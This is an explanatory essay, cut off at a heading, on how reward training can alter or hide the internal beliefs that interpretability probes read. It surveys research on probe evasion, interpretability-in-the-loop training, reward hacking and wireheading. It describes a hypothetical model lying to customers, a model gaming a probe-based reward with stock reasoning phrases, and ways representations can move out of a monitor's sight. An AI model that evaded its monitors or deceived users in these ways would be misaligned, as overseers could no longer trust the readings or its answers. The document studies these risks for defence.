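# Whether reward learning can overwrite the beliefs that interpretability tools read

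## Beliefs, rewards and the tools that read them

Interpretability tools estimate what a neural network represents by examining the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Reward learning, which is any training that changes a system so that it gets more reward, may also change those numbers. Suppose a company is training a language model to sell phones and rewards it for every sale. A customer asks whether a certain phone is waterproof. The model answers yes, although the manual in its training text makes clear that the phone leaks. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, classifies "this phone is waterproof" as false. The model's answer sells phones, so the training keeps rewarding it.

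The probe's reading depends on what the reward changes. The reward may change only the statement, so that the model still encodes that the phone leaks but writes the opposite, and the probe still flags the mismatch. It may change the belief, so that the model encodes the phone as waterproof. Or it may change where the network stores the belief. The model then still encodes the leak, but in a form the probe does not detect, and still uses that information when a technician asks about water damage. The probe's output changes to "true" in both of the last two cases, so the reading alone cannot show whether the model has lost the fact or stores it where the probe does not detect it.

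Developers increasingly depend on such readings. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, from seeking a full account of neural networks to safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour during training and deployment and investigating incidents afterwards. The team made this change partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

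### How the tools work

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a series of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then transforms every token's vector. The vector for the last token at the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Activations are the values the network computes for a particular input, while weights are parameters that stay the same across inputs and change only during training.

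To build a linear probe for truth, researchers collect the activations that a few hundred or a few thousand statements of known truth produce, and fit a direction $w$ and an offset $c$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here $h$ is the activation vector and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe never receives the text itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare it to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a sentence. A common grade for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one: 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Probes can target much besides truth. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect,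 in real time, when a model is collecting reward by cheating on its task.

A probe tests for one concept chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features. It is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from these features, using only a few at a time, in the hope that each will correspond to one concept. Researchers turned to this method because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things; the best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread that evidence and can study neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this on open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity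 search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using a neuron as a detector requires no fitting, but it offers no obvious protection against reward learning, which can change what makes the neuron fire.

Other tools translate activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve on the Jacobian lens, which uses a linear map at each intermediate layer to read out the concepts that the model represents there. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a natural language autoencoder to produce running prose. The autoencoder has two halves, which both start as copies of the model under study. One half turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. During an audit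 of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model represented a conversation as a test but did not mention it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly require the description to be faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

Probes, sparse autoencoders and translators into text are all readers: tools that take in activations and give out a reading.

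### Learning from prediction and learning from reward

A language model gets most of its information about the world from prediction training. The trainers give it the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the token that follows, and adjust the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The adjustment follows a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error and is calculated backwards from the output through all the layers. Agents that act in a game or a physical environment can learn in the same way. The part of an agent that learns to predict observations and the results of actions is its world model. In both cases, a mistaken picture of the world tends to produce mistaken predictions, and the next adjustment shifts the weights toward correcting the mistake.

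Reward isn't tied to the facts in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards higher-rated answers. Usually a second model learns to imitate the raters and then does most of the rating. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at "telling users what they want to hear", which is often but not always the truth.

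Two pieces of machinery recur in nearly every system that learns from reward. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state, a thought or a plan, and lets a system judge an option before the reward arrives. A policy gradient is a rule for changing behaviour directly. The system samples an output $y$ in response to an input $x$, receives a reward $R$, and changes its weights $\theta$ by

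$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the system gave to that output and $\eta$ is a small step size. Outputs that a high reward followed become more likely, in proportion to the reward. In the phone case $R$ enters as a single number, the sale. It scales an adjustment to every weight that affected the probability of the answer "yes", and some of those weights may sit in the layers that work out whether the phone leaks. No term in the formula depends on whether the answer was true.

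Engineers can restrict which parts of a network training adjusts. A stop-gradient passes a signal forward unchanged but makes the backward calculation treat it as a constant. If one module feeds another through a stop-gradient, the second module learns to use the first module's output, but the second module's errors never alter the first.

Training of either kind can also cause representation drift, a change in the activations that the same input produces. Drift may leave a belief intact but make a probe inaccurate, because the probe's direction $w$ was fitted to the old activations. Researchers can use a refitted probe, trained again on the current model's activations, or a frozen reader, applied to a copy of the model that reward training never updates. A frozen reader stays calibrated, but it measures how the old copy represents a piece of text, and the model that wrote the text may now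 represent it differently.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Some critics reject talk of belief because a language model only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a process selects for with how the resulting system succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans track the truth in at least some domains because doing so helped. Similarly, a phone seller rewarded for sales rather than truth still does better with an accurate picture of the phone and the customer, and Herrmann and Levinstein observe that the same holds for a model trying to deceive. This gives some reason to expect a belief to survive a reward for denying it, at least when the belief has other uses. But the argument is only about incentives, so the effect of a given training run still has to be measured.

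A belief representation is internal activity that encodes what a system takes to be true and that the system uses to choose what to do or say. Herrmann and Levinstein offer four criteria for recognising one, and each is a matter of degree.

The accuracy criterion requires decoded beliefs to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to be right. The test questions have to be settled ones, such as capital cities, but on settled questions many other properties coincide with truth. A probe that tracked "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners" would also pass. For example, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that identified true statements with high accuracy, on datasets that contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations in earlier work, accuracy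 on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even though they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original data.

A coherence test would have exposed that failure. A reading that assigns high confidence to a statement should assign low confidence to its negation. It should hardly change when somebody rephrases the statement, and it should stay consistent across combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A tester can check all of this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the two probabilities still have to add up to one. Coherence is not enough on its own, however, because a reading that tracks "believed by most Westerners" can be about as coherent as one that tracks "true".

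Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, so that a probe fitted on cities also reads beliefs about numbers or job applicants. This requirement is partly a matter of convenience. A model could track truth in a different format for each topic, but then nobody could read its beliefs on a topic where the answers were unknown. The evidence is mildly discouraging, because Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction of truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

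The remaining criterion, use, separates a belief from information that is merely present in a network's activations. A classifier can extract a great deal of information that the network itself may never use, so researchers test for use by changing the activations and observing the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to somebody going out in the rain. If an experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation was functioning as a belief. A probe with a perfect AUROC could still fail this test. Such tests are easy for grammar. Changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are". Beliefs are harder to test, because what a system does with a belief depends on its aims and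 on an overall algorithm that nobody understands well.

In the phone seller example, the use criterion distinguishes a lost belief from a relocated one. If the model still gives the technician correct advice about water damage, it probably still represents the fact somewhere, regardless of the old probe's output. But the criteria apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein decline to set a standard for how beliefs should change while training alters the weights, and they doubt that anyone yet knows what stability to require. Anyone who wants to show that reward learning didn't change a model's beliefs therefore has to choose that standard too.

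### The warning against training on readings

So far the company has used the probe only to observe the model. It might now be tempted to use the probe in training, by subtracting reward whenever the model answers "yes" while the probe's output is "false". That would be interpretability-in-the-loop training, in which a reader's output helps set the reward or the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce).

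*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) opens by quoting two versions of the standard objection to such training. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule against what he called "the Most Forbidden Technique". Under his rule, developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method by which the model arrived at it or on the technique they use to inspect that method, because they need that technique to find out when something has gone wrong.

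Suppose the loss includes a penalty $\lambda p$ on a linear probe's reading $p$, which indicates deception. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the activations is $\lambda\, p(1-p)\, w$, so the penalty falls fastest when the activations move opposite to the probe's direction $w$. This expression does not distinguish a model that has stopped deceiving from one that encodes the deception along some other direction. In the phone case, honest answers would end the penalty, but so would a sincere belief that the phone is waterproof or a belief about the leak that the probe misses, and the last two would preserve the sales. The probe would also give the company weaker evidence, because a low reading indicates little once training has pushed it down.

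The argument establishes that such training can teach a model to hide problematic thoughts from the interpretability tool, but how often this happens is a question for experiment. Byrnes nonetheless fully accepts the argument for existing systems, and calls straightforward interpretability-in-the-loop training of language models "almost definitely a very bad idea". The one exception would be a tool thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, which Byrnes considers a long shot.

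### Byrnes's two stores

Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on theories of the brain, thinks that evolution nevertheless built something of this kind, with compassion as the example. A person feels bad when they see a friend suffer, and also when they merely come to believe that a friend in another city is suffering. On Byrnes's account, the second reaction is triggered by a pattern of activity in the person's learned world model, not by the sight or sound of the friend, so some innate circuit must in effect be reading beliefs and setting reward accordingly. Yet people do not usually lose the ability to represent that their friends are suffering.

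The proposed explanation is that the brain holds beliefs and desires in separate stores and updates them by separate rules. What people want can differ from what they expect. It is unclear how well neuroscience supports this separation, and one commenter under the essay doubted that it does for anything as complicated as caring about other minds. Byrnes suggests, as a deliberately oversimplified model, that desire is a learned linear function of beliefs. The function takes a thought or plan from the belief store and gives it a single score, positive if it seems good and negative if it seems bad.

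The scheme can be drawn as two boxes, beliefs and desires. The belief box passes thoughts and plans to the desire box, which scores them. Predictive learning updates the belief box, and the reward signal updates the desire box. An interpretability tool reads the belief box, and its output feeds into the reward signal. No arrow runs directly from the reward signal back to the belief box, or in Byrnes's words, "The loop doesn't close." The reward therefore creates no gradient that would make the tool less faithful.

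A little algebra shows what the missing arrow accomplishes. Let $b$ be the vector of beliefs and $d$ the weights of the desire store, so that a plan's score is $d \cdot b$. When a reward $r$ arrives, the error is $\delta = r - d \cdot b$, and ordinary gradient descent on the squared error changes the desires by

$$\Delta d = \eta\,\delta\, b.$$

In a network without a barrier, the same error would also push the beliefs in the direction $\delta\, d$. Suppose the belief "my friend is in pain" has $b = 1$, the reward is $-1$ and the current desire weight is $-0.5$. The score is then $-0.5$ and the error is $-0.5$. The desire weight becomes more negative, as it should, so the system minds the friend's pain more. But the push on the belief is $(-0.5)\times(-0.5) = +0.25$, so $b$ would rise above 1. The system would represent more pain than the evidence supports, because the exaggeration helps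 the score match the reward. If training could also raise the reward by following a gradient back through the reader, that gradient would push $b$ down, towards the comfortable belief that the friend is fine. In an artificial network, a stop-gradient wherever beliefs feed the desire store or the reader removes both pushes, so that only the prediction errors change $b$.

This argument applies to any method of reading a model's activations, because it depends only on whether training based on the resulting score can change those activations. Byrnes told one commenter that the method could be a linear probe or, in principle, a team of people who pause the model after every step, study its activations for a week and return a score for scheming from 0 to 10.

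Even in theory, the protection only keeps reward from directly rewriting beliefs. It doesn't guarantee that the reader will detect the beliefs that matter. For example, a person can understand that somebody is angry but have learned, without intending to, to direct attention so that this understanding never triggers the usual reaction. The belief store still works in such a case, but its connection to desire has weakened. Byrnes thinks this happens often in humans. According to a footnote dated 13 February 2026, reward can also still favour an evasive plan if the belief store already contains one.

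The scheme also does not apply to current language models. Byrnes calls the separation of the two stores "a huge disanalogy between LLMs and brains". A language model has no separate place for its desires, and a reward can adjust the same weights that prediction shaped. Someone would have to build the barrier, and the beliefs it protects would have to be good enough to be worth protecting. Byrnes accepts that the approach may not be viable at all, and recommends it for further study as a "not-obviously-doomed" research direction.

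## The routes by which a reward can change a belief

A barrier between reward and belief protects the belief only if it blocks every path between them. Byrnes's diagram omits a single arrow, from the reward signal to the belief box. But a real system has more than two parts, and reward can reach its beliefs through several of them. Activations depend only on a network's weights and inputs, so reward can change a belief only by changing the weights that produce it or the inputs to those weights.

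### How to audit a design

An auditor works backwards from the activations that the interpretability tool reads, listing every weight and input they depend on. This list should include the data that trained those weights and, in a system that plans, the plan under consideration, because the activations differ from one plan to another. The auditor then lists everything that the reward helps to set: the losses, the value estimates, the actions, any filter that keeps high-scoring outputs for later training, and the choice of which training run to keep. Reward has a path to the belief wherever an item on the second list affects an item on the first. For each path, the auditor records what blocks it.

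*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws such paths as causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow means that one quantity can affect another. The paper uses them to work out when an agent has a reason to interfere with its own reward. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through some variable to the reward, the agent can't get reward by influencing that variable. If there is a chain, an effect is possible, but its size may be zero. An audit can therefore rule out a route when the path is missing, but has to measure the effect when the path exists.

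An auditor also has to know which paths training can differentiate along. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) say that one quantity "deterministically influences" another if no random draw lies between them. Training can differentiate along such a path if each step is smooth. A language model samples its words, so a random draw usually lies between its weights and the reward for its answer, but none lies between its weights and a probe's reading of its activations on a given text.

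The audit identifies four routes by which reward learning can change a system's beliefs. Training can differentiate through the reader, update weights that beliefs and actions share, select among plans the system can already form, or change what the system later observes.

### Differentiating through the reader

Suppose the phone seller is more likely to claim that a leaky phone is waterproof when it believes the customer won't check the manual. Let $h = wx$ be the strength of that belief, where $x = 1$ is the input and $w = 0.8$ is a weight inside the model (unlike in the earlier formulas, where $w$ was the probe's direction). A probe reads $h$. To discourage such lies, the company sets the reward to $-h$ for the false claim and zero for an honest answer. For simplicity, the example ignores the money from the sale and uses a learning rate of 0.1.

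If the trainers put the reading straight into the loss and differentiate it, the derivative of $-h$ with respect to $w$ is $-x = -1$. One step gives

$$w = 0.8 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.70,$$

and $h$ falls to 0.70 as well. Seven more steps would take it to zero. The customer is exactly as unlikely to check the manual as before, but the model no longer represents this where the probe looks. Nothing in the calculation used the model's answer either, so the belief would fall even if the model had no way to act on it.

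The warnings against interpretability-in-the-loop training describe this route more directly than the others. Even *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay that defends research in this area, describes differentiating through a probe as giving the model "strong gradient signals on how to break it".

### Updating weights that beliefs and actions share

The company could instead treat the probe's reading as an ordinary reward, which is a number attached to an answer after the model has given it. The derivation of the policy gradient shows what this changes. The expected reward for an input $x$ is

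$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y),$$

a sum over possible answers $y$ of each answer's probability times its reward. If $R(y)$ doesn't depend on the weights, only the probabilities have a derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the model's own answers:

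$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Trainers can't sum over every possible answer, so they sample some and average. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, extends the argument to a sequence of actions. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$.

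The derivation never needs the slope of $R$. Schulman and colleagues point out that the method works even when the reward jumps from one value to another and has no useful derivative. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* accordingly tells programmers not to treat sampled actions and rewards as differentiable when using automatic differentiation. A scalar reward therefore closes the route through the reader, because the probe's direction never enters the update and training receives no information about how to move the activations to lower the reading.

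There is a catch in the assumption that $R(y)$ doesn't depend on the weights. It fails when the probe reads the model in training, because a change in $w$ then changes the reward for the very same answer. Schulman and colleagues give the full formula for that case:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_\theta R + R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

A standard policy-gradient program computes only the logarithm term of the gradient. In the phone example, averaged over both answers, $\nabla_\theta R$ contributes $-0.690$ to the gradient for $w$ and the logarithm term contributes $-0.171$, so the program leaves out about four fifths of the true gradient. This omission protects the probe, and an engineer who corrected the gradient by adding the missing term would reopen the route through the reader. With a frozen reader, the reading depends only on the text, so $\nabla_\theta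 R$ is zero and the program's gradient is already complete.

The logarithm term still reaches the belief. Let the model make the false claim with probability $\sigma(uh)$, where the action weight $u$ is 1, so that the probability is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.690$. Suppose that the model makes the claim and receives a reward of $-0.8$. Trainers usually subtract the reward they expected and call the difference the advantage; with an expectation of zero, the advantage is also $-0.8$. The derivative of the claim's log-probability with respect to $w$ is $(1 - 0.690) \times u \times x = 0.310$, so

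$$\Delta w = 0.1 \times (-0.8) \times 0.310 \approx -0.025,$$

and $h$ falls from 0.80 to about 0.775. No derivative of the probe appears anywhere. The belief weakens because it helped to produce an answer that training is making less likely. The action weight $u$ falls too, to about 0.980. Both changes reduce the odds of the lie, and about 60% of the reduction comes from the weaker belief. The company wanted a model that knows the customer won't check and tells the truth anyway, and this update produces something a little different.

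If the company had given both answers the same penalty, the average effect would have been zero. An honest answer with a reward of $-0.8$ would push $h$ up by about 0.055, and since the model gives that answer 31% of the time, the pushes from the two answers would cancel on average. OpenAI proves the general result that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over a model's own outputs. A reward can therefore shift shared weights, on average, only if it is higher for some outputs than for others.

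That result allows one fairly safe use of a probe during reward training. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, propose using the probe only to set the baseline, the number subtracted from each answer's reward. They compute it from the probe's scores on the other answers sampled for the same prompt, so it can't favour one answer over another. This may reduce noise in training without changing its average direction. They wrote the code for this but did not run the comparison.

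#### Whether a scalar reward can teach a model to hide

People who accept this algebra still disagree about how much it protects a probe. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that the internal representations are part of the policy, and that reinforcement learning exists to optimise things that have no usable derivative. On this view, moving a probe from the loss into the reward slows evasion but doesn't prevent it. A commenter replies that representations can change without changing behaviour. If every weight that writes to the model's internal vectors is multiplied by one matrix, and every weight that reads from them by the inverse, all the features rotate while the behaviour stays the same. A reward can favour answers that trigger the probe less, but when the answer is the same, it doesn't favour activations that trigger the probe less.

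The phone example supports the commenter's claim, at least for a small step. Shrinking $w$ and enlarging $u$ by the same factor leaves $uh$ unchanged, so the probe's reading drops while the model behaves as before. Near the starting point, this rescaling moves $(w, u)$ in the direction $(-0.8, 1)$. The policy gradient points along $(1, 0.8)$, and the dot product of the two directions is $-0.8 + 0.8 = 0$, so the policy gradient contributes nothing to the rescaling. Differentiating through the reader gives an update along $(-1, 0)$, whose dot product with the rescaling direction is 0.8, so part of that update lowers the reading without changing behaviour.

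The cancellation is exact only for tiny steps of plain gradient training. Most large models train with optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately, which can break it. The cancellation also doesn't cover answers that differ in wording and happen to produce weaker activations, which training on a reward will readily reinforce. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists how much harder a probe is to break without gradients as an open question. So the essay against detached probes is right that a scalar reward isn't safe, but the two methods apply different pressures, and an auditor should record them separately.

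#### What a stop-gradient adds

If the engineers put a stop-gradient between $h$ and the action weight, the same penalty lowers $u$ to 0.980 and leaves $h$ at 0.80. The lie becomes less likely, and only the part of the model that controls behaviour changes.

A value estimate needs the same treatment. Suppose that the system predicts its reward with $V = vh$, starting from $v = 0$. The reward of $-0.8$ produces an error of $-0.8$, and the update is

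$$\Delta v = 0.1 \times (-0.8) \times 0.8 = -0.064.$$

With the stop-gradient in place, $h$ stays at 0.80. This step alone is weak evidence that the barrier works, because with $v = 0$, $h$ would have stayed the same without it. At the next step, without the barrier, an error of about $-0.749$ times a value weight of $-0.064$ would push $h$ up to about 0.805, the same kind of exaggeration as in the example of the friend in pain. With the barrier, $h$ remains at 0.80 and $v$ keeps falling towards $-1$, where the estimate matches the reward. A test of a new barrier should therefore run more than one update or start from a partly trained value function.

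### Selecting among plans the system can already form

Even if the barriers hold and reward never changes a belief weight, the system still uses its learned values to decide which plans to pursue. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* originally treated keeping reward from updating beliefs as enough to stop the interpretability tool from undermining itself. Byrnes added a correction on 13 February 2026, after a discussion with Rhys Gould.

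In one scenario, a probe for deception helps to set the reward, and the belief store already contains two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that doesn't. Predictive learning doesn't favour the evasive plan and wouldn't create it if it were absent. But if the system happens to try that plan, it gets more reward, and something like a policy gradient makes it repeat the plan more often. A worse case is a plan that only partly evades the probe and gets slightly more reward. Reward can reinforce that plan, then a slightly more evasive variant, and so on until the system fully evades the probe.

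So reward can't directly write an undetected deceptive plan into the belief store, but it can reinforce one that turns up there. Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of training doubles the odds of such a plan. A plan that starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 becomes more likely than not after 14 rounds. A plan with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but few designers could show that the probability is exactly zero. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* uses the same ratio when it supposes that a probe misses only one lie in 10,000, an assumption it calls absurdly generous. The essay argues that reinforcement learning would still find the missed lie, because it has already taught models to solve problems in a single attempt that they previously wouldn't have solved in 10,000.

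That comparison comes from language models, in which reward can rebuild the machinery that proposes plans. Byrnes's design does not let reward do this, and Byrnes still considers it "much less obviously doomed" because the reward has to work with whatever plans the learned structure of the belief store allows. Nobody has tested the design in this form. The argument is also considerably weaker because reward might reach a full plan through a series of partial ones, and a store rich enough to model people well probably contains many of the intermediate steps.

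An experiment by Yeung and Ramaswamy suggests that such selection needs little new behavior. They trained a half-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles with a correctness probe's score as the only reward. The score climbed to 0.99 while the share of puzzles solved fell from 57% to 32%. In a companion run, the model filled every answer with stock phrases of careful reasoning, such as "let me analyze this step by step". An ordinary model trained on correct answers used that style heavily in about 15% of its outputs, and the probe had learned to associate it with success. Reward could change all the weights in these runs, so they can't show how much selection would achieve alone, and one student project with a model this small is thin evidence. Still, the model raised its score by using a style that models of this kind already had.

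Selection can also make an interpretability tool's output misleading without changing any belief, because the tool detects what is active and reward influences which thoughts become active. Motivated reasoning in people may work this way. Byrnes describes a similar case, in which a person learns not to pay attention to somebody's anger.

### Changing what the system later observes

A system's actions also affect the evidence it learns from. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 phones leak, and customers mention a leak only if the model asks how the phone is doing. A model that asks everyone collects 300 complaints in 1,000 conversations. Complaints lead to refunds, so reward training teaches it to ask only one customer in ten, and the number of complaints drops to 30. If the company then continues prediction training on those conversations, the model learns that 3% of them contain a complaint about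 leaks. That figure is correct for the conversations, but a model that used complaints to estimate how many phones leak would come to believe that leaks are rare. Every update behind that belief would have come from genuine prediction error, so no stop-gradient would have blocked it. A company that trains its next model on text written by the current one opens the same route on a larger scale.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Their main example is a news recommender that its owners grade on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its grade by getting better at prediction or by changing the users until they are easier to predict. Such shifts aren't always bad, since a good collision alarm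 also changes its own data by preventing collisions.

Whether a learner exploits the opportunity depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step, which makes later errors smaller. In another test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, although it is meant to maximise only the immediate reward. With ordinary gradient training, learners almost never exploited the future benefit in either test. When the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best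 20%, large populations often did.

Population-based training matters for an audit because it copies whole networks, including the weights that hold beliefs. A stop-gradient can't prevent this, because it only blocks derivatives and copying doesn't use them. Population-based training also removes some of the protection that a scalar reward gives a probe. The policy gradient doesn't favour a network that has merely disguised its beliefs, but selection between networks would if the probe's reading counted towards the score. A developer who runs several training jobs and keeps the one with the highest reward is doing this kind of selection on a small scale.

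The effect can also appear without outer selection. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, has no population to select from. Yet even when set to maximize only the present reward, it cooperated 80–90% of the time on the prisoner's dilemma in three of five runs. The learner's current move correlated with its previous one, so cooperation appeared to raise the immediate reward.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated the news recommender. Population-based training improved its accuracy faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows how selection amplifies the effect, not how often it occurs in real recommenders. Their remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that none of them stays to benefit from its own changes. It brought behaviour close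 to normal in both simple tests but failed in the recommender.

#### Agents that control their own inputs

The extreme case is an agent that can rewrite its observations outright. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box", a program that the agent supplies and that sits between the world and the agent's senses. A reward-seeking agent uses it to set its reward permanently to 1, the maximum. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to such a box being available and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without it, then using the box is worth at least $p$, and refusing it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box by the time that

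$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, this threshold is two thirds.

The effect on beliefs depends on the agent's goal. Ring and Orseau consider four idealised agents, each with access to a box that can alter its observations. The reward-seeking agent can falsify its reward signal and leave its other observations alone, so it may go on seeing the world accurately. The agent that aims to predict its inputs does best by programming the box to show something monotonous, which blinds it to the world. Prediction error therefore keeps beliefs accurate only while nothing chooses actions in order to reduce it. Only the agent that seeks observations it can't yet predict has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally and assume unlimited computing power, so the results describe incentives and don't forecast what a trained network would do.

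One proposed remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its raw observations. Everitt and colleagues, who credit the idea to Bill Hibbard, give the example of an agent rewarded for pushing diamonds into a goal area. If the reward is computed from the camera image, the agent can earn it by sticking pictures of diamonds on the camera. But a world model that has to predict later images can predict them better if it keeps track of the real diamonds, because the agent can clear the lens again. The agent would therefore earn reward only for real diamonds if the reward were computed from that model's beliefs.

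The remedy makes the reward depend on how the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs. If the function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can earn reward by entering them. The function also has to adapt to representation drift, which is change in how the model encodes its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of one model that encodes 90% confidence in a state of the world as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and another that encodes the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$. If training turned the first model into the second, an unchanged reward function would start to reward the opposite behaviour.

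An agent that foresaw such a change might try to prevent updates to its world model. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the agent plan as though its future self will keep using the present model. The agent then has no reason to influence the model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether the task is done, since otherwise no evidence could correct the agent's beliefs about it. The model must also be accurate about more than diamonds. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while drying its hair. Changing how the agent plans doesn't stop a training program from sending a gradient into the world model, so the design still needs the barriers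 described above.

### The conditions for separation

A design keeps reward out of its beliefs if it meets one condition for each route.

| Route | Condition that closes it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiating through the reader | The training program treats the reader's score as a constant, or the reader works on a frozen copy | Calculate gradients backwards from the score; every belief weight should receive exactly zero |
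| Updating shared weights | Only prediction errors update the belief weights, and reward never decides which copy of them survives | Run several updates from reward alone, including any selection between networks, and compare the belief weights before and after |
| Selecting among plans | The system can form no plan that earns more by escaping the reader | Search for high-reward plans that the reader misses |
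| Changing later observations | Rewarded actions don't determine the data from which beliefs learn | Train a second world model on data gathered without the reward, and compare the two on questions with known answers |

Engineers can verify the conditions on gradients and weights exactly, because they are facts about a program. If an update from reward alone changes any belief weight, the barrier is incomplete. The condition on plans has no such exact test, because a search that finds no evasive plan may have been too weak, and a more capable system will form plans that an earlier search did not cover.

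The condition on data is easy to meet with a fixed dataset collected before reward training began. It is much harder to meet when an agent has to learn from its own experience, because its actions affect what data it sees. Such an agent can at least gather part of its data through actions that reward training didn't influence. In the phone example, the company could make the model ask a random tenth of its customers about leaks, regardless of the effect on sales, and estimate the leak rate from those conversations alone. The estimate would be near 30% even if the model had stopped asking everyone else.

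## What reward training does to beliefs inside language models

Nothing in ordinary reward training prevents the reward from changing a language model's beliefs, so training can weaken a belief that helps to produce a penalised answer. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters in a real model, where the same representation may serve many other purposes.

After such training, the phone seller's belief about the leak may be lost, moved to a different direction in activation space, or intact but unreported. Each outcome predicts a different pattern of measurements:

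| Outcome | Probe fitted before training | Refitted probe | Other tasks that need the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Near chance | Near chance | Wrong answers |
| Moved | Less accurate, perhaps near chance | Accurate | Right answers |
| Unreported | Accurate | Accurate | Right answers |

Results may not match any one row exactly. If a belief has shifted slightly, the old probe may still rank statements correctly but have its cutoff in the wrong place. A refitted probe can also succeed by finding information that the model never uses, such as a fact copied from the prompt.

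### When the report changes and the belief stays

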